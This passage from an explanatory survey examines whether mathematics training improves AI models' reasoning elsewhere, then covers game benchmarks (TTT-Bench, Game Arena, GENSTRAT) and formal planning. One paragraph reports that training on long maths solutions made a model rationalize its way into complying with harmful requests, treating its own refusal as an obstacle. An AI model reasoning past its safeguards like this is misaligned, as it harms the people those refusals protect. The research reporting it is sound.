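| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's text reports seven declines for one of the two models trained on short solutions and eight for the other, but its table shows six for each. Many of the gains and declines are only a point or two.

LIMO fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 817 mathematics examples, which raised its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, from 26.4% to 44.5%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model much logic, but they did make its answers longer. On LogiQA, another logic test, its average response grew from about 410 tokens to 2,300.

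The models in the table have different starting points, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of long solutions. Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating it by taking the questions behind s1.1, having GPT-4o shorten the solutions, and training the same starting model on them. The resulting model scored 59.6% on LogiQA, compared with 73.9% for the model trained on the long solutions and 65.4% for the starting model. It also scored lower than the starting model on every other general test except GPQA Diamond.

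The benefit of training on long solutions does not appear at once, however. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the disappointing result by training Qwen3-14B for a single pass on about 20,000 long solutions. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics often dipped and then rose above the base model's. GPQA Diamond ended at 63.3%, up from 44.1%, and IFEval at 68.9%, up from 64.2%. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, so they may have measured scores during the dip.

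Repetition seems to help. With the same number of training steps, a model scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond after eight passes through 2,500 examples and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Solution quality also matters. When Ren and colleagues used short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, Qwen3-14B fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench. Training on the long solutions improved the 14-billion-parameter model on a broad range of tasks, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse, even at mathematics.

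After training on long mathematics solutions, the models also complied with harmful requests more often. By a rule-based count, 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests contained a rationalization, such as treating the request as educational, up from 6.3% for the base model. Training on short solutions to the same problems raised the share only to 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as another obstacle.

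These results undermine the rule that reinforcement learning transfers and fine-tuning does not. When Ren and colleagues compared the two methods with matched questions and numbers of updates, fine-tuning did better on all five of their reasoning tests, with mixed results elsewhere. They do not claim that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power.

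Mathematics in a model's original training data also has mixed effects. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without mathematical text, substituting other text to keep the total the same. Including mathematics raised scores on competitive programming problems from CodeForces by 37%. It lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a given program will do, and by 3% on HellaSwag, the common-sense test that the big companies used to report. Mathematics takes up room in the training data that other text could have filled, and experiments on finished base models do not measure the effect of losing that text.

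### Why some training spreads and some does damage

Huan and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations less than fine-tuning does. To measure this, they gave the model the same questions before and after training and recorded the numbers each layer computed. They projected these numbers onto the two directions in which they varied most and measured how far the average shifted. On mathematics questions, it shifted by 8.5 after reinforcement learning and by 19.2 after fine-tuning on long solutions.

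They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each next token before and after training, using a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval, the difference was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions. One prompt asked for a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the email, while the fine-tuned model produced thousands of tokens of contradictory reasoning about the instructions and never wrote it.

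The idea is plausible, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from text it already tends to write, while in fine-tuning it has to imitate another model's writing. But the internal measurements do not fit the scores very well, so the size of the shift evidently does not determine how much performance is lost. On the non-reasoning tests, the shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after fine-tuning on long solutions (38.2), although the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. Fine-tuning on short solutions produced a shift about three times as large (113.7), but the resulting model scored higher than the one fine-tuned on long solutions.

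The amount of change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does not explain the difference either. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, examined the same trained models and found that each method had changed about 98% of the parameters, by nearly the same total amount. This result is surprising because the fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher, and someone should check it.

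Bai and colleagues also built a test that separates five skills: calculation, listing all possible cases, tracing a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed fairly evenly across the five. Fine-tuned models varied more, and on mathematics the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model did worse than its base model at calculation, process tracing and recall. Even performance is not necessarily strong performance, though, and both methods transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks. The results do not explain why the two methods differ.

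*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tries to predict which subjects a model will improve in before it is trained, by estimating which of its internal features will shift. The method was designed for fine-tuning. When the researchers applied it to a Qwen model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its predictions correlated poorly with the actual changes.

Cheng and colleagues offer a different account, in which training changes how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. They split the writing of an answer into two stages:

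$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

In this theory, the model first picks a strategy for a problem with some probability, then uses it to produce an answer. Suppose a base model sets up equations 20% of the time, checks cases one by one 30% of the time, and answers straight away 50% of the time. Mathematics training rewards the first two strategies equally. In the idealized limit of the theory, the model stops answering straight away and keeps the other two strategies in their old proportions, which makes their probabilities 40% and 60%. Its skill at carrying out each strategy doesn't change. The chance of picking the right strategy therefore doubles on a task that only case-checking can solve, but falls from 50% to zero on a task that calls for a direct answer.

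This account explains both the gains and the losses, and why they depend on the starting model. The evidence for it is suggestive. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. But 12.7% of the new responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may be new, or the base model may use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. Another language model identified the strategies, which adds some uncertainty.

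### From games and social tasks to mathematics

Transfer can also run the other way, from a game to mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Training on 20,000 long worked examples raised Qwen3-14B's score from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Countdown contains no physics or chemistry, so the gain on GPQA's science questions probably came from habits such as backing up after a dead end and checking the result. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, barely improved on AIME after training on the same examples.

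*MARO* (2026) reports that training models through interaction in simulated groups of agents improved their mathematics and instruction following, with only modest gains on MMLU. More complex social settings produced larger gains. The paper attributes these gains to the strategic planning and adaptation that such settings require, but better scores alone cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

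Games can also teach habits that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that a model may learn a rule like "King beats Queen" instead of a general method such as listing the cases and calculating the expected value of each. To counter this, it gives more weight in training to games in which the model reasoned abstractly.

Mathematics may be unusually easy to improve by training on other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training raised its MATH-500 score, and science benefited somewhat from the other subjects, but logic and puzzles improved almost only with training on logic and puzzles. By contrast, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports strong transfer between domains for the standard reinforcement learning method on two small Qwen models.

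Gains on MATH-500 in particular may also be unreliable, since even random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's score in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If nearly any training raises the score, a rise after training on games or social tasks is weak evidence that those tasks teach mathematics.

### How far the tests were from mathematics

Most of the non-mathematical tasks in these experiments resemble exams. GPQA Diamond, HEAD-QA and LogiQA pose self-contained questions with one right answer, and LiveCodeBench sets programming problems that can be marked automatically. A model that learns from mathematics to work step by step towards a checkable answer should do better on all of them. The gains on these tasks are real, but they show transfer only to problems that are similar in form to mathematics problems.

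Most of the evidence on planning comes from ACPBench, where a model picks answers to questions about plans without having to carry one out. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's score by 12 points and lowered Gemma's by 4.

Results for everyday reasoning are worse, or at least less consistent. WinoGrande tests common sense by asking which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, all five models with continued pretraining, or with fine-tuning on science questions or short solutions, scored 1 to 5.5 points lower on it than their comparison models. On MC-TACO, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score in both experiments and lowered Gemma's by 8 points. There is almost no evidence on strategic reasoning, because none of the main studies of mathematics training had the trained model play against an opponent.

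The experiments show that a higher mathematics score does not guarantee improvement elsewhere. Qwen more than doubled its AIME score but got worse at following instructions. Scores in science, programming and logic often rose with the mathematics score, however, so the experiments do not show that mathematics is a poor guide to reasoning in general. The outcome depends on the training method, the length and quality of the solutions, the length of training, and the starting model.

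All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Leading developers train much larger models on mathematics, programming and many other tasks together, and a gain from training on one kind of task alone may shrink or disappear when the others are included.

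## Strategic reasoning: games against an opponent

The experiments on mathematics training barely tested strategy, so the evidence has to come from benchmarks built on games. In some, a model is given a position and must choose the best move, which a program can check like the answer to a mathematics problem. In others, models play whole games against one another and are scored by wins or chips. A few ideas from game theory help us judge what each kind of test measures.

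### Best response, equilibrium and hidden information

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and it may involve chance. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against one particular strategy of the opponent's. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is Alice's average payoff when she plays *s* and Bob plays *t*, then *s*\* is a best response to *t* when

$$u(s^*, t) \ge u(s, t) \quad \text{for every strategy } s.$$

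Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for one chip a round, and Bob plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Alice averages 0 with rock, +0.25 with paper and −0.25 with scissors, so her best response is to play paper every time. If Bob notices, he can switch to scissors and win every round.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with equal probability. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. Here the average is zero, and it stays at zero even against an opponent who plays rock so often that always playing paper would earn 0.25 a round.

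Hidden information is anything relevant to a game that one player knows and another doesn't, such as the cards in a hand. Poker has hidden information, while chess and noughts and crosses don't. A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals that their hand is strong whenever they bet, so a good player sometimes bluffs, and does it unpredictably.

With enough time, a player can calculate an equilibrium from the rules alone, or a best response if they know the opponent's strategy. But they can't predict what a particular opponent will do from the rules alone. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat making this prediction and working out how it should affect one's own choice as central to strategic reasoning. By their definition, Twenty Questions needs deduction but not strategic reasoning, even though two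 people play it.

The other player can also be a partner. In one of the games that Wang and colleagues use for training, a speaker names features of an object until a listener identifies it. Suppose the objects are a rough circle, a smooth circle and a smooth square, and the speaker says "circle". The word fits both circles, but a speaker who meant the rough one would have said "rough", which fits only that object, so the listener should guess the smooth circle. Wang and colleagues designed such games partly because chess and poker require a lot of expertise beyond anticipating another player.

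### TTT-Bench

TTT-Bench, published by Mishra and colleagues at AMD in June 2025, makes the clearest case for testing strategy. It has 412 questions, about a hundred from each of four games.

| Game | Board | How to win | Free positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3×3 grid | Three in a line | 4 or 5 |
| Double | Two 3×3 grids that share a column | Three in a line within one grid | 8 or 9 |
| Cubes | The 12 corners of two cubes that share a face | Four corners in one plane of a cube | 5 to 7 |
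| Squares | 25 points on a 5×5 grid | Four points that form a small square, upright or tilted | 18 or 19 |

Each question describes the board in words, lists the moves so far and asks where the next player should go. A program generates the positions and finds the answers with three rules, which it applies in order:

1. If the player can win at once, the winning moves are correct.
2. If not, and the opponent is threatening to win next turn, the blocking move is correct.
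3. If neither applies, any move that makes a fork is correct. A fork is a position with two threats, of which the opponent can block only one.

The squares of a 3×3 board are lettered A to I, row by row from the top left. Alice holds A and E, Bob holds B and I, and it is Alice's turn. She can't win immediately, because Bob's stone on I blocks the diagonal through A and E. She has no threat to block, because no line contains both B and I. She can still force a win with a fork, a move that threatens two lines at once. Playing D threatens A-D-G and D-E-F, and playing G threatens A-D-G and C-E-G, so the program accepts either move. Her other moves, C, F and H, lead only to a draw if Bob replies correctly.

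Such questions mostly test the ability to look a move or two ahead on an unfamiliar board. Mishra and colleagues describe them as requiring players to reason about their opponent's intentions, but the right move is the same whatever the opponent is like, as in a chess puzzle with a forced checkmate. A short program can find the fork by checking lines.

The answer key also omits some winning moves that require looking further ahead. In one of the paper's sample questions, Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and the accepted answers are the forks at G and I. But D also wins by force. It threatens G, so Bob has to play there, which gives him a threat at E. Alice blocks at E and now threatens both F and I. F also wins, although it makes no immediate threat. A model that chose either D or F would get no credit. It is unclear how many other fork questions have this flaw.

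A model can also get full marks with faulty reasoning, as on MATH-500. In another sample, Bob holds B and G against Alice's A, C and D, and his winning move is H. The model LIMO chose H but wrongly concluded that the game would end in a draw if Alice replied correctly, when Bob wins whatever she does.

### What the TTT-Bench scores show

Of the 26 open models that Mishra and colleagues tested, Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the highest average over the four games. These are its Pass@1 scores in percent, by the kind of move that the position called for:

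| Game | Win at once | Block | Make a fork | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1 | 95.8 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Double | 96.1 | 95.6 | 51.4 | 78.1 |
| Cubes | 63.1 | 72.3 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Squares | 75.6 | 91.3 | 36.8 | 60.1 |

Forks were the hardest. In the paper's examples, models tended to block a threat that the opponent might make later instead of creating two of their own. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models handle short-term thinking well but struggle with long-term strategy. The results for cubes and squares don't fully fit this conclusion, because QwQ-32B blocked the opponent's wins more reliably than it took its own. Finding a winning plane or tilted square from a list of letters may be hard even when it would win the game immediately.

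On average, the 26 models scored 41 points lower on the games than on MATH-500 and 5 points lower than on AIME 2024. This surprised Mishra and colleagues, who had expected models that do well in mathematics to do even better at games that people play as children. They took it as a sign of a fundamental gap in the models' reasoning.

That inference has several weaknesses. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and the 41-point gap mostly reflects how easy MATH-500 had become, with 17 of the 26 models scoring above 90%. The odds of guessing correctly also differ. A random whole number has about a one in a thousand chance of being right on AIME, while a random free square on the ordinary board is right at least a fifth of the time. The smallest s1.1 model scored only 4.5% on that board, far worse than random guessing. Bad strategy can hardly explain a score that low, and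 it is more likely that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

The smaller gap, between the games and AIME, comes entirely from the smaller models. The ten models with 32 billion parameters averaged 63.8% on both, while the other sixteen scored about 8 points lower on the games than on AIME. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 74% and 72% on the games and about 80% on AIME, but they had only one attempt at each game question.

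The games and the mathematics also ranked the models similarly. Across the 26 models, the correlation between AIME score and average game score is 0.88, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, so a model's AIME score alone gives a good estimate of its game score. Part of the correlation comes from size, because models with more parameters do better at both.

Unlike the main experiments on mathematics training, the results include six pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that other developers had trained further on mathematics. The starting models are the small versions of DeepSeek-R1 known as R1-Distill.

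| Starting model | Further trained version | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of the four games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | STILL-3 | 27.5 → 30.6 | 13.7 → 14.9 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | DeepScaleR | 27.5 → 40.6 | 13.7 → 17.7 |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | Light-R1 | 54.4 → 58.3 | 38.5 → 33.4 |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | AceMath-RL | 54.4 → 69.2 | 38.5 → 51.2 |
| R1-Distill, 14 billion | Light-R1 | 66.9 → 75.4 | 54.4 → 62.4 |
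| R1-Distill, 32 billion | Light-R1 | 69.6 → 77.9 | 54.9 → 69.2 |

Five of the six models improved at the games, and the largest gained more on them than on AIME. The developers used different data and methods, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is some evidence against the idea that mathematics training fails to improve simple game reasoning.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that describing the boards only in text may add needless difficulty, since a person would normally look at the board. They call the games trivial for humans but report no human scores. Most adults would surely do well on the ordinary board, but it is less obvious how they would do on two joined cubes, given only a list of lettered corners. Human data can be collected for new games. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models with people on 121 grid games, most of them new variants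 of noughts and crosses, with about 20 people answering each question. However, participants judged the likely outcome of a game and how much fun it would be, and did not choose moves.

Mishra and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Ordinary chatbots of that time could play badly even at standard noughts and crosses. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a match in which Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked an immediate win and then lost to GPT-4o. The results on solved card games below show that current models play much harder games almost without error, so the TTT-Bench scores are best read as a record of what earlier models could do.

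### Familiar games and public tournaments

Benchmarks in which models play whole games don't need an answer key. GTBench, which Duan, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early collection of such games. Leelawat and Griffin list noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Nim and negotiation among them. An opponent can exploit a mistake that no question writer thought of. But advice on these games is widespread online, so contamination is hard to rule out.

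The best-known public tournament is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, started in 2025 with chess. In the opening exhibition, OpenAI's o3 won every game, including a 4–0 final against Grok, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. A knockout of four-game matches measures skill poorly. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking is instead based on more than a hundred games between every pair of models.

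Game Arena added two games of hidden information, poker and Werewolf, in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to expose the secret "werewolves" among them. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Werewolf comes much closer than chess to strategic reasoning in the strict sense, because a villager has to work out why someone said one thing and voted another way. Results in Werewolf also depend heavily on persuasion and on the quality of a player's teammates.

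Kelly also writes that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than brute-force calculation, and that their written thoughts mention ideas such as king safety. Neither the ranking nor a score on chess puzzles can confirm this.

Playing against an opponent doesn't make a task strategic, either. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another and are rated on the results of these duels, but it hardly matters to the solver who wrote the puzzle. The ratings correlate with scores on two conventional exams, GPQA Diamond (0.77) and Humanity's Last Exam (0.69).

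Tournaments are expensive to keep up to date. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a hundred games per pair comes to 6,600 games, and each new model has to play all the others. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, reduces the cost with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength θ and sets the chance that player *i* beats player *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

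Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model a 73% chance. Once a few matches have shown that one model is clearly stronger, further matches add little information, so the software runs matches between pairs whose order is still in doubt. Across ten games, including board games, games of hidden information and social games, this reduced the amount of play by about 62%.

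### GENSTRAT: card games made to order

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids familiar games by using a program to generate new betting games for two players. Like poker, the games are zero-sum and have hidden cards. The program varies the deck, the hands, the order of betting, the scoring, and extras such as auctions or chances to peek at the other player's cards. Researchers can reproduce any game exactly from a number called a seed, or use a new seed to generate another.

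One of the generated games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips and puts three of the chips into the pot. Between the two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the end, the cards count at face value, with the jack at 11 and the king at 13, but a pair of jacks adds 3 and each king subtracts 3. A king is worth the same as a ten, so habits from ordinary poker are misleading. The model receives the full rulebook, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, where it has to discover the rules by playing.

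Random drawing produces many bad games, so the program rejects those that are too long, that clearly favour one seat, or that contain rules which hardly ever take effect. Of 12,351 draws, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these, picking each new game to be as different as possible from the ones they already had. They then measured every game on five axes by simulating play between simple programs, without using any language model:

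| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the choice between moves depends on the unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How much the choice between moves depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a player gains by taking its own hidden cards into account |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best move costs |

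Temporal contingency turned out to matter most for the results, and its name is slightly misleading. At each decision, the researchers simulate every available move under many possible continuations, with different hidden cards and different later play. They then split the variation in the payoffs into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{move}} + V_{\text{future}} + V_{\text{move} \times \text{future}}$$

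The first part arises because some moves are better on average, the second because some futures are luckier whatever one does, and the third because the best move differs from one future to another. The score is the third part's share of the total, averaged over decisions. In a game with a single move, for example, Alice guesses which side of a hidden coin is up and wins or loses a chip. Neither guess is better on average and neither side of the coin is luckier, so all the variation is in the third part and the game gets the maximum score of 1, even though it has no later moves to plan for. Shadarevian and colleagues give an equivalent example and acknowledge that the axis doesn't separate planning from unseen cards.

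### The tournament and its ranking

Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each a single deal. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played in September. To even out luck, the two models play each deal twice, swapping seats. They keep no memory between deals and don't know whom they are playing.

To rank the models, Shadarevian and colleagues estimate a strength *α* for each one from the chip margins:

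$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 0$$

Here *y* is the number of chips that model *i* gains minus the number that model *j* gains, and *ε* is luck. Since the loser loses what the winner gains, winning 3 chips counts as a margin of 6. The method is like Bradley–Terry but also uses the size of each win. The last column below gives each model's score in November 2026 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

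| Model | Strength, all 50 games | Strength, 8 hardest games | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 | 1487 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 | 1472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 | 1502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 | 1452 |
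| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 | 1318 |

Based on the strengths, GPT-6 Astra should beat Llama 3.3 70B by 0.72 + 2.56 = 3.28 chips a game. The actual margin when they played each other was 3.20.

The broad tiers are reliable and don't change when any one game is removed. The order at the top is uncertain, because the September models each met only three to five opponents and the uncertainty ranges of the first four models overlap. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. A ranking by wins alone correlates with the ranking by chips at 0.77, since some models win often but win little. Checks after the tournament found unclear wording in 34 rulebooks and a bug that had affected about 1% of matches. When the researchers replayed affected games with the errors corrected,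 no model moved by more than one place.

The gap between the first- and last-placed models is 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, 1.7 times the overall gap of 3.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest" partly by which features of a game had separated the models. Their checks address this fairly well. The eight games with the highest temporal contingency, chosen without looking at any results, show a gap of 5.2 chips. Higher stakes explain some of the increase, but after the researchers adjusted for them, the gap on the hardest games was still 1.35 times the overall one, so harder games do separate the models modestly better.

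### Near-perfect play in the smaller games

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games, which gave them a perfect opponent. Ten models played against this opponent on identical deals from both seats. The five strongest almost broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88.

They also checked 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 solved games for regret, the number of chips a move gives up compared with the best move when everyone plays the rest of the deal at equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. For the strongest models as a group, the share fell from 98% on the easiest third of these games to 93% on the hardest third, and for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%. Only two of the 16 hardest games in the tournament were small enough to score this way, so the analysis mostly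 leaves out the games that best separate the models.

Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy also doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random, but loses every round to anyone who has noticed. The models have a mild form of this weakness. Shadarevian and colleagues asked each model for its move ten times in each of a set of situations where a perfect player would choose at random among several moves. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations.

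The models lose little by being predictable in these games. If a model played the rest of the game perfectly, an opponent who knew its habits could win about 0.02 chips a deal from GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 from the weakest models. The loss could well be larger against an opponent who plays the same model many times, which the tournament didn't allow.

### Reading an opponent

The results so far could come from calculation alone. To test how well models deal with a particular opponent, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies as computer programs, which other models then played against. The player received a description of the program's strategy in one version of the test but not in the other.

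On five solved games, the researchers could score play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when told the opponent's strategy and 0.81 when not told, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.) Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both conditions. Strong models respond almost perfectly when they know what the opponent will do and, as any player would, do clearly worse when they don't.

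A three-card game shows how much this can matter. Each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and it is public knowledge who holds the queen. The other player is equally likely to have the jack or the king, and may bet. At equilibrium, this player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, so 13 of every 22 bets are honest and 9 are bluffs. At the game's stakes, the holder of the queen then does equally well by calling or folding.

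GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out correctly in their reasoning. But the other models hardly ever bluffed, so a bet nearly always meant a king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which happened to be right. GPT-6 Astra bluffed, as the theory allows, but against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so it lost six chips on each bluff. Although GPT-6 Astra was the best player in the tournament, its strength on this game was −0.95. Its mathematics was correct, but it misjudged its opponent, and a single deal gave it no chance to learn how that opponent played.

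The wider results are consistent with this. Stronger models did better mostly in games with high temporal contingency and many possible situations, and their lead was smaller in games where the choice of move depends more on the opponent. Another language model graded 9,778 pieces of the players' written reasoning. Models that reasoned more about their own cards won more chips in games where hidden cards matter most, and models that planned ahead more won more chips in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning more about the opponent was not linked to winning more chips. These are only correlations, and models may simply think more carefully about their cards when the cards are decisive.

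GENSTRAT only partly tests strategic reasoning in Wang and colleagues' strict sense. Its games require players to handle hidden information and to expect sensible play. But players face an anonymous opponent for only one deal, so they can learn almost nothing about how that opponent plays. Shadarevian and colleagues agree that studying how models adapt to an opponent will require longer contests.

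### What new games rule out, and what they don't

Using a newly generated game almost completely removes the worry about contamination, because the model can't have memorized the best moves in a game that didn't exist when it was trained. But it may well have learned general lessons from poker, for example that bluffing works better with the worst hands than with middling ones. Such a lesson is just as useful in a game with an unusual deck and a penalty for kings. Shadarevian and colleagues don't try to exclude this, because they want to measure the use of general strategic knowledge in new situations.

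A good result on a new game shows that a model can apply what it knows to unfamiliar rules, but not that it worked out the principles of strategy for itself. Three of TTT-Bench's four games were new, for example, but models could have learned the idea of a fork from guides to noughts and crosses. The benchmark's questions and answers have also been public since 2025, so later models may have seen them.

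Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether models were merely recognizing poker by measuring how far each game was from two simple, well-studied kinds of poker. After controlling for the five axes, they found that this distance did not affect how well a game reproduced the overall ranking. This makes simple recognition unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about general lessons because all 50 games involve betting.

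Tests on other games are more informative. The researchers predicted each model's strength on ten newly generated betting games before anyone had played them, and the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.96. The models ranked much the same on ten card games without betting as on the original 50 games (a correlation of 0.83). The researchers also tested the models on six games of quite different types: three card games, a board game with hidden territory, a market in which firms compete, and a contract negotiation. Each game's ranking correlated with the original one at between 0.66 and 0.88, and the six games' combined ranking correlated with it at 0.95.

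Individual models still did better in some games than in others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market but only sixth to eighth in the three card games. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more for themselves. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

A ranking might carry over from one game to another simply because some models are better at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with the LMArena scores, using a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree once their shared agreement with a third is taken out:

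$$r_{bn \cdot g} = \frac{r_{bn} - r_{bg}\, r_{ng}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{bg}^2)(1 - r_{ng}^2)}}$$

Here *b* stands for the 50 benchmark games, *n* for the six new games and *g* for general ability as measured by LMArena. Across the ten models that played the new games, *b* and *n* have a correlation of 0.95, and *g* has a correlation of 0.72 with each. The formula gives (0.95 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.90. The benchmark therefore predicts play in new games much better than LMArena does, and it measures something relevant to that play that LMArena doesn't. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten models, and its 95% range is 0.34 to 1.00.

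LMArena is an odd stand-in for general ability, however. Its voters reward tone and clarity as well as reasoning, and the top six models in the tournament are within 30 points of one another. A mathematics score would have been a stricter control, because most of these games were decided by skills close to those used in mathematics, such as weighing probabilities and following the consequences of a move. If a mathematics score predicted results in the new games as well as the 50 card games do, the case for a separate strategic ability would be much weaker. Shadarevian and colleagues did not make that comparison.

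## Planning and learning the rules of an unfamiliar setting

Players in GENSTRAT get a full rulebook and face an opponent. In a planning problem, the solver has no opponent and knows the whole situation. Some newer tests provide no rulebook either, so a model has to learn by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning.

### Planning as a formal problem

Researchers write a planning problem as a set of facts that hold at the start, a list of actions, and a set of facts that must hold at the end, called the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts that it adds and deletes. Taking action *a* in state *s* produces the new state

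$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a), \quad \text{provided that } \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

Here pre(*a*) is the set of preconditions of action *a*, del(*a*) is the set of facts it deletes, and add(*a*) is the set of facts it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing every goal fact, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

In the earlier block problem, C starts on A with B beside them, and the goal is A on B and B on C. With a robot hand to move the blocks, the full plan has six steps:

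| Step | Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Put B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, the hand is empty |
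| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Put A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and the goal is complete |

A program checks each plan one action at a time and rejects it at the first action whose preconditions aren't met. It doesn't compare the plan with a stored solution, so any valid plan gets credit. This avoids the missing answers that spoil some TTT-Bench questions. It is also easy to make the problems harder by adding blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten in 58,941,091.

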